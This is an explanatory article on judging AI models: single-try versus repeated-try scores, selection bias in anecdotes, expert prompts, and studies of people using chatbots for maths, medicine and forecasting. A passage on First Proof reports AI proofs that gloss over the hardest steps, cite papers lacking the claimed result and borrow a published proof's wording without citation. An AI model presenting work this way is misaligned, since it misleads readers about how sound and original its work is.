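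The most lenient standard, pass@100, has the opposite fault. It requires only one right answer in 100 tries, so a guesser would pass almost every multiple-choice question. Even with four tries, a guesser would pass 68% of them.

Setting the temperature to zero is the usual way to make a model repeat its answers, but the models Meincke and colleagues tested this way were still inconsistent. Removing the instruction about the answer format reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right by 8.6 percentage points, but hardly changed the share it got right most of the time. The researchers also compared prompts that began with "Please" and "I order you". The success rate on individual questions differed by up to about 60 percentage points, but the differences nearly cancelled out over the whole test.

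Both models were already behind the best ones when the report appeared, and neither used built-in reasoning. Newer models score far higher on these questions, so the percentages are out of date. Tests of newer models on much easier questions show whether the inconsistency has disappeared.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes such a test. Most people can answer its 544 questions without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

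The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names or the layout of a picture. At least three of four people had to solve the original with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers gave 18 models each question six times, without tools, and used the answers to estimate the results of four tries per question, or 16 per family. These are the results for six of the models:

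| Model | One try | At least one of 4 | All 4 | At least one of 16 in a family | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
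| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two columns, which ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This compares a very lenient standard, getting at least one of 16 answers right across the four questions, with a very strict one, getting all 16 right. For four tries at the same question, the gap is only 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra but still 31 for Flash-Lite.

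Most of the top model's mistakes come from a few questions that it fails nearly every time. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, that figure would be only 70%. Across all the models, about half the shortfall under the strict standard came from questions they got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions they got right only some of the time.

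More thinking time mainly made the models more consistent. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from its low to its high reasoning setting, the share of families with all 16 answers right rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. The share with at least one right answer was close to 100% at both settings.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong at least once. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the results are less relevant to a student who types a question. On the families without pictures, the top nine models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of cases.

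It is also unclear how well people would do under the strict standard. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to repeat a question or solve its variants. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, people would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. But their mistakes may be concentrated on particular questions, so the real figure could be much higher.

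Chance also limits how precisely the test can rank models. The researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families, which is the right method for related questions. On the score that requires all 16 answers to be right, the margin is 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which came second with 86.9%. Comparing the two models family by family would better show whether the difference between them is real.

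### Which standard suits which user

Pass@1, preferably measured on questions like the student's own, is the score to look at for a student who asks one question, reads one reply and can't check it. A high pass@4 doesn't help this student, because the right answer may be in one of the three replies they never saw.

Consistency matters more over a whole course. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and a student asks 20 independent questions, it has only a 54% chance of getting them all right. A teacher who recommends a model to a class of 30 has a similar problem even with a single question, since each student may get a different reply. The chance that all 30 students get a correct explanation is pass^30.

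A student who can't check an answer can still ask again in a new chat. If each reply independently has a 70% chance of being right, two replies will both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases one is right and one is wrong, and a student who notices the contradiction knows to look in the book. If the replies agree, the chance that they are right is at least 84%. But this calculation doesn't apply to a question the model always gets wrong, because the second reply may repeat the mistake.

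Pass@k is the better guide for someone who can recognise a right answer, as long as checking is quick. A programmer can run a program against a set of tests and ask again if it fails. With a 70% chance of success each time, this takes 1.4 tries on average, and a wrong reply wastes little time. If each check takes an hour of laboratory work, pass@1 matters much more.

The same person may need different standards for different parts of one question. The student with the credit card data can check a regression coefficient by running the regression, so an occasional wrong number from the model matters little. They can't as easily check the explanation of why the sign changed, so they depend on the first reply being right there.

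## What does a single case of expert-level help show?

Most people choose a model based on a few of their own conversations and what others post about theirs. Suppose an immunologist sincerely writes a typical post: "I asked a hard question in my field and it answered like an expert." Her readers still don't know how many other questions she had tried, how much of the answer was already in her question, or whether anyone else checked the reply. They also don't know whether the answer was already in a journal, or what she would have found in the same time without the model.

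### Tries that nobody mentions

Suppose her post could be about either of two models. On hard immunology questions, the weaker model is right 5% of the time and the stronger one 80%. If she announces one question in advance, asks it once and gets a correct answer, that result is 16 times as likely with the stronger model (0.80 / 0.05). Statisticians call this figure the **likelihood ratio**. A reader who had thought both models equally likely should now be about 94% sure that she used the stronger one (16/17).

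Now suppose she asks 100 independent questions and posts only the best reply. The weaker model has a 99.4% chance of giving at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the stronger one is almost certain to, so her post is little evidence for one model over the other.

| Tries behind one posted success | Weaker model has at least one success | Stronger model has at least one success | Likelihood ratio |
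|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| 3 | 14% | 99% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 40% | nearly 100% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 79% | nearly 100% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

Trying many times is a problem only if she leaves out the failures. If she reported all 100 results, readers would know almost for certain which model she had used, because one would get about 5 right and the other about 80.

The unreported tries may also be other people's. If 1,000 immunologists each ask the weaker model one question, about 50 get a correct answer. If only those 50 write about it, readers see 50 honest posts from people who each tried once. Embarrassing mistakes spread the same way. A model that is right 99% of the time would give 1,000 users about ten wrong answers to post, so a collection of mistakes is no better guide to how often a model fails.

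### Expertise in the prompt

The immunologist's question may also have contained much of the answer, like the statistician's prompt about card debt. She might, for example, have already narrowed the cause to one of two receptors.

Anthropic's work on protein design shows how much a prompt can contain. Claude designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests showed which ones did. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes minimal human involvement beyond the information in the initial prompt. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, that prompt was a protocol of about 16,000 words, and Claude also had established design software and up to 12,500 hours of processing on advanced chips. Two Claude models had overall hit rates above 20% across 15 targets, but the rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%,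 so a post about only the best target would also have been misleading. The experiment is good evidence of what Claude can do with a detailed protocol. A beginner might do well copying the protocol for a similar target, but would struggle to write one for a different task.

In another case, the effect of expert instructions was easier to see. Anthropic describes how researchers used a Claude agent to help diagnose rare diseases. Without instructions, the agent's approach differed substantially from a clinician's. The researchers interviewed an expert, wrote down the diagnostic process step by step and gave it to the agent, which followed it and performed well.

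An expert's knowledge can also affect the result after the first reply. An expert who recognises a wrong answer can ask again until the model gives a right one, while a beginner may accept the first reply. If the expert posts only the last reply, readers can't see the corrections.

A dispute over a biological discovery also concerns how much people steered the model. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes enzymes associated with repeated stretches of DNA, a pattern reminiscent of the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. It calls the discovery autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research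 at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

Mestre's team had studied the system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that its biologists couldn't see that input. If that is true, the Copenhagen work doesn't count against the model's ability, and it makes the finding more credible because two groups reached it separately.

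"High-level direction" could mean "look for something unusual in these genomes" or "look for this family of enzymes next to repeated DNA". The second instruction would already contain much of the discovery. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 for further study. Outsiders would need the prompts and the full logs to work out who chose that enzyme family and who picked the 20.

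### Who decided that the answer was right

Someone who says an AI model answered "like an expert" may be describing the tone of the reply more than its content. In June 2026, mathematicians refereed proofs by AI systems for First Proof, a project that tests such systems on research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Some proofs cited papers that didn't contain the result they were cited for. Someone who skims a proof like this will see mostly careful, correct work.

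Having other models check the answer doesn't always help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), whose author does research on such systems, describes a piece of number theory that three AI tools reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. A specialised checking system called OSVerify then found one. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, it also found mistakes that the company's internal model had overlooked. Mistakes in a proof are often easy to repair, but only once someone notices them.

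The immunologist is better qualified than most people to judge a reply about immunology. However, she was hoping for a particular answer, and she may fill a gap in the argument without noticing because the missing step is obvious to her. A student reading the same reply may get stuck at that gap.

### Answers that were already published

A model can answer a hard question by working it out or by finding a paper that the expert hasn't read. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive publicly claimed that a model had worked out what it had actually found in the existing literature.

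Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website listing the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a claim about GPT-5's work on these problems grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom objected that the model had found papers that already solved them. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an OpenAI-led collection of case studies, puts the Erdős work in its chapter on literature search.

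The ten cases were weak evidence that GPT-5 could solve research problems, but quite good evidence that it could help a mathematician, since even the person who maintains the list had missed those papers. A student may not care whether the model derived an answer or looked it up, at least until they ask a question that no published work answers.

A system can also adapt a known proof, which falls between finding an answer and solving a problem. One First Proof problem resembled a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the published proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, but thought someone without it might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting that proof. Several solutions borrowed Schwartz's phrasing, in places line by line, without citing the paper.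 Adapting a proof takes mathematical skill, but a reader who didn't know the original would have credited the systems with the main idea too.

### What would have happened without the model

The immunologist might add that the model saved her a week. She is then comparing the afternoon she spent with her estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model, and people can misjudge this even in work they know well. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes two trials with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

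In the first trial, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't apply to current ones. But better tools don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

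The second trial began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (the interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. AI probably helps most with the missing tasks, so METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger.

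The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Posts about impressive answers leave out failures, while these trials left out some likely successes, so selection can distort the evidence in either direction.

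Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the earlier gap between belief and measurement. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had that gap in mind. A real gain in 2026 seems likely, but neither the survey nor the second trial is a good guide to its size.

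### When one case is enough

Most of these objections no longer apply if the claim is only that something is possible. If someone says that AI can't contribute to the proof of a famous open conjecture, one correct proof that AI contributed to refutes this, even if it took a thousand tries.

In 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered the proof in November. They also posted a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the check took less than 48 hours, according to the news list AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) mentions another proof from that year, generated by AI, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can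 break down in finite time under a smooth external force. This proof also has a Lean version.

With a machine-checked proof, readers don't have to rely on the impression of the person who asked. Nobody could have copied this proof from the literature, because it contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the check doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The Clay Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided who should receive the money, because its rules predate AI.

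Famous successes are also a poor guide to how often a model succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and the other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the researchers didn't count it because the attempt cost $405. On the 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics in *OpenProblemBench*, GPT-6 Astra had an average judged solve rate of 14%, and every other configuration was below 8%. These are impressive results on problems that specialists had failed to solve, but someone who brings a model their own open problem should still expect it to fail.

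Anecdotes are useful for deciding what to test. Epoch AI says Erdős problems had already become an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability, and that it built FrontierMath Erdős to make that measure more rigorous. Physics World describes how a user solved another Erdős problem by prompting a language model directly, and quotes Bloom's impression that AI does much better at some types of mathematics than others. A benchmark with enough problems of each type could show whether that impression is correct. One verified case can also justify an investigation. If a model has given a beginner working instructions for something dangerous even once, a developer doesn't need to know the success rate before looking into it.

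### Turning a story into a test

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about AI in research: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. The immunologist's post specifies the field but leaves out most of the other details. First Proof was designed to supply the missing details for mathematics.

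Each main batch consists of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors have solved them but never posted the solutions online. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the informal pilot. The organisers published the problems with encrypted answers, let anyone try them for about a week and asked for complete transcripts. They didn't grade the solutions or verify how much people had helped. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, but by methods outsiders couldn't inspect.

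For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received the same file of problems and had 24 hours to make one attempt, without human help. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports, costs and logs, including those for failed attempts. In the third batch, in October 2026, wrong answers could also receive negative scores, so giving no answer was better than submitting a wrong one.

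The underlying models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), and the scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with other OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
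| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five left blank) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. The press release also notes that for each of the ten problems, at least one of the five systems found a solution. This is selection again, because it picks the best system for each problem afterwards, and someone using a single system should not expect that result. Ten problems is also a very small sample, so the 95% intervals are wide, from about 56% to almost 100% for nine correct answers and from about 35% to 93% for seven.

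First Proof removes human help during the test, but an expert still writes each problem. In their account of the pilot, Abouzaid and colleagues argue that much of the most important research consists of working out what the question is, which First Proof leaves out. The test also has no comparison group of mathematicians working without AI. The contributors recorded how long their own solutions took, including four to five weeks for one in the second batch and four to five months for another. These times suggest how valuable a correct answer could be, but they don't show how much faster a mathematician would work with the system.

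The immunologist could run a small version of such a test. Before opening the chat, she could write down five questions from her recent unpublished work and the points a good answer must include. She could then ask each question once, keep every reply, and have a colleague mark the replies and human specialists' answers without knowing which came from the model. The stronger model from the start of this section would get at least three of the five right 94% of the time, and the weaker one about 0.1%. But she would need hundreds of questions to tell a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

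To find out whether the model is better than a search engine, she would also need comparable colleagues to answer the questions using only search. If she wants to recommend the model to her doctoral students, they should write the prompts themselves.

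## Does a model's own score predict how well people do with it?

In the invented regression trial, Model A was right 96% of the time when tested directly, but the students who used it were right only 84% of the time. Studies with real people have found both smaller and much larger losses, and a few have found gains.

### The same questions for models, people and both

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions from the exam-style test MMLU to compare GPT-4o, a weaker model called Llama 3.1 8B, and people working alone or with a chatbot that ran on one of these models. The main study had 650 paid participants in the United States, who earned a bonus of 10 cents for each right answer. Each participant answered a few questions alone and nine with the chatbot. Half the groups tried those nine alone first, and the others went straight to the chatbot.

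The researchers measured the model-alone score in two main ways. In the letter-only test, the model received five worked examples and had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text test, it received the question and the options and could reply in any form. The last column of the table covers people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Questions | Model | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with the model |
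|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| High school maths | Llama | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| College maths | Llama | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| Conceptual physics | Llama | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
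| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

The letter-only scores differed from the assisted scores by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores differed by 10. A model limited to one letter can't work through a calculation first, but in a chat it usually can. For GPT-4o, the free-text score was still higher than the assisted score in every subject except moral scenarios. For Llama, it was close in mathematics but 23 points too low in moral scenarios, where people were much better than the model.

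GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average in the free-text test. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points when they tried the question before using it. Someone deciding whether a small, cheap model is good enough could easily reach a different decision depending on which comparison they saw.

The model-alone scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was 0.45 for those who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for the others. Noise explains only part of the mismatch. Only a few people answered each question with each model, but in simulations by Chang and colleagues, noise alone would have left a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94. Adding people's unaided accuracy on each question to the prediction raised the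 correlation only to 0.63 and 0.55.

The losses were probably larger than they would be for some students, because participants couldn't copy the question into the chat. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate people who have a question in their heads, and they regard the free-text test as a good estimate of what happens when someone pastes the question in. A student with a homework sheet on the screen may therefore do better with GPT-4o than the figures in the last column, but this doesn't apply to a student puzzled by their own data, who has no written question to paste.

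### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss in a medical trial. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK each imagined themselves in one or two of ten situations, such as having a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They had to name the medical conditions they had considered and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

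The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 65.7% of cases (GPT-4o), 67.0% (Llama 3) and 73.2% (Command R+). Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so at least about half of those whose model had mentioned one must have left it out of their answer.

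heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that the control group did better, at 47%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Part of the loss in accuracy at naming conditions may come from the scoring, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This can't explain why the control group did better, unless its members wrote longer lists. It also doesn't affect the results for choosing what to do, because everyone gave one answer.

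### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave no warning

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it in that scenario answered correctly.

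The writer of an exam question has already decided which symptoms matter, put them in medical terms and, in this benchmark, listed the possible answers. A person with a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention without knowing which ones a doctor would want to hear about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by interviewing the patient, which the exam questions didn't require the models to do.

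The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients. A second language model received the scenario, talked to the first model and answered the same two questions. These patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their answers were also much more alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

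The simulation also did not show which scenarios would be difficult. When simulated patients using GPT-4o were 10 points better at choosing what to do in one scenario than in another, real people were only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to those of real people.

### From the request to the final answer

Three rates determine how often people end up with a right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in a share *a* of conversations. People keep a right answer in a share *k* of those conversations, and in a share *c* of the others they find the right answer anyway. Then:

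assisted score = a × k + (1 − a) × c

A large difference between two models' own scores can shrink when people use them. In a hypothetical example, one model gives a right answer in 85% of conversations and another in 60%. If people keep 90% of the right answers and recover from 30% of the wrong ones, they score 81% with the first model and 66% with the second, so the gap falls from 25 points to 15. The weaker model's mistakes might also be easier to spot. If people recover from 45% of them, their score with that model rises to 72% and the gap falls to 9 points.

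Missing information lowers *a*. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant gave more information later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to say.

Small differences in wording can also make a very big difference, Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). In an extreme case, two participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

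Chang and colleagues examined the same kind of loss in questions that GPT-4o always got right in the free-text test. In more than 300 conversations about such questions, the participant still ended with a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the participants had not started with a close rewording of the question, and many had asked something related but ambiguous. The researchers classified the conversations with another copy of GPT-4o, which may have mislabelled some.

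A model can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an assistant designed to do this. It asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary assistant. The paper reports that people who tried both with their own health questions were more satisfied with the one designed to ask, though this doesn't show whether they ended up better informed.

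People also lose accuracy when the model gives them the right answer alongside wrong ones. In the medical trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choices, some participants cited the model's tone, with one saying it "seemed pretty confident".

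People can also rely on the model too much. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomised trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Teams with access to a model were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the teams without it gave more varied answers. The students with the model also talked to each other less, so a teammate was less likely to object.

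Users also correct models. In ChatBench, people who had first answered a question alone changed 54% of their wrong answers to right ones after using the chatbot, and only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. They overruled Llama's mistakes more often than GPT-4o's. Their questions also sometimes helped a model reach an answer that it almost never found alone. On questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time in the free-text test, some conversations still ended with the participant answering correctly, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had supplied the answer.

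Only 34% of ChatBench conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers it and the user submits that answer.

### What newer models change

The models in both studies date from 2024, so people might do much better with current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The models they tested already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, which suggests that even perfect medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points on that measure. Larger gains would have to come from better conversations, in which the model draws out missing details and makes clear which suggestion matters most.

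Advice on what to do left more room for improvement, and a newer product still made serious mistakes when giving it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. No patients took part, so this is a model-alone result. With real users, further information could have been lost in the exchange.

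Doctors seem to benefit from newer models in studies where they don't have to describe the case to the model themselves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions alone and then saw the answers of a model that had received the same questions and options. Their accuracy improved, although they sometimes followed wrong advice. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), junior physicians wrote better diagnostic reports after seeing support from the Chinese model DeepSeek. Neither study had a group that reviewed the cases a second time without a model, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

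The DeepSeek comparison also involved only seven physicians. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial, needed 35 physicians in each group, by its own calculation, to detect a difference of 16 percentage points.

A pilot study of forecasting included a more recent general model, Gemini 3 Pro. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams estimate the probability of 30 real events that would be decided between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams worked without a model, and others used one of four models. The score is the squared error of the forecast multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 25.

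| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's forecast | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with the model | 9 | 3.8 |

The 42 people who worked with a model had an average error of about 13.6, only slightly better than people alone and far worse than the models alone. The nine best forecasters did slightly better than the best single models, which had an error of 4.6. But Ming sorted people into the three groups after observing how they worked, and the groups are small. The results also combine Gemini 3 Pro with three weaker or older models, so they don't show how well people do with Gemini alone.

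The medical result needs a larger test with laypeople. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has run one with 6,360 participants, comparing AI assistance with an ordinary internet search. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists July 2025 as the completion date, so even that trial predates the models of 2026. The most direct test would be to repeat the ten British scenarios with a current model and new participants.

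### When people and models together beat either alone

People and models can do better together if they tend to miss different questions. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, set up trivia tournaments where this was likely, because the question writers deliberately combined things that people find hard, such as precise recall, with things that models find hard, such as indirect cultural references. The 23 players were experienced competitors, and their teams could choose from 16 AI systems.

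In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations, and then made a final decision. The teams did better than either the people or the systems alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a right answer when neither the players nor the AI systems had started with one. With practice, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

The players still made some poor decisions. Across 1,440 decisions, teams more often missed a correct AI suggestion (3.9%) than dropped their own right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%). They were most likely to miss a correct suggestion when the other AI system agreed with their mistake. When people and AI disagreed, the systems' stated confidence was close to useless for telling who was right.

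These conditions were favourable. The players knew the subject, discussed each question and didn't have to write prompts, so incomplete requests couldn't worsen their results. A beginner who types a vague question alone has none of these advantages.

The ChatBench figures show that a combination can also have the best average without being best in most subjects. Weighted by the number of questions, people who went straight to Llama got about 69% right, compared with 64% for Llama alone in free text and about 61% for people alone. In three of the five subjects, though, the combined score was between the other two. The combination had the best average because Llama helped people with mathematics and people overruled it on moral scenarios. With GPT-4o, people got about 78% right, well above their unaided score but below the model's 87%.

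### Skill at using a model

People differ in how much they get out of a model, and this seems to be partly a separate skill from working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the ChatBench answers of 667 people with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and this predicted held-out answers better than a single ability did.

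The correlation between people's skill without AI and their skill with it was 0.34, so the two share about 12% of their variation (0.34²). Among people who answered more questions alone, which makes the estimate more precise, the correlation was 0.64 and could plausibly be as high as 0.79. Even at 0.79, 38% of the variation in skill with AI would be unrelated to skill without it (1 − 0.79²). Weaker participants gained the most from the models, but the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI.

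Riedl and Weidmann also had language models rate how much each person's prompts took account of what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with high ratings did better with AI but not significantly better alone. Ming found something similar in the forecasting pilot, where scores on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspective predicted how accurate people were with a model, but scores on a test of general cognitive ability did not.

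The ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a clear and complete prompt gets a better reply whether or not its writer thought about the AI's point of view. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length and readability of the prompts, but they acknowledge they can't establish the cause. Most people also answered only three questions alone. That is enough to study differences across the whole group but far too few to rank individuals, so a school couldn't use these estimates to decide which students need lessons in using AI.

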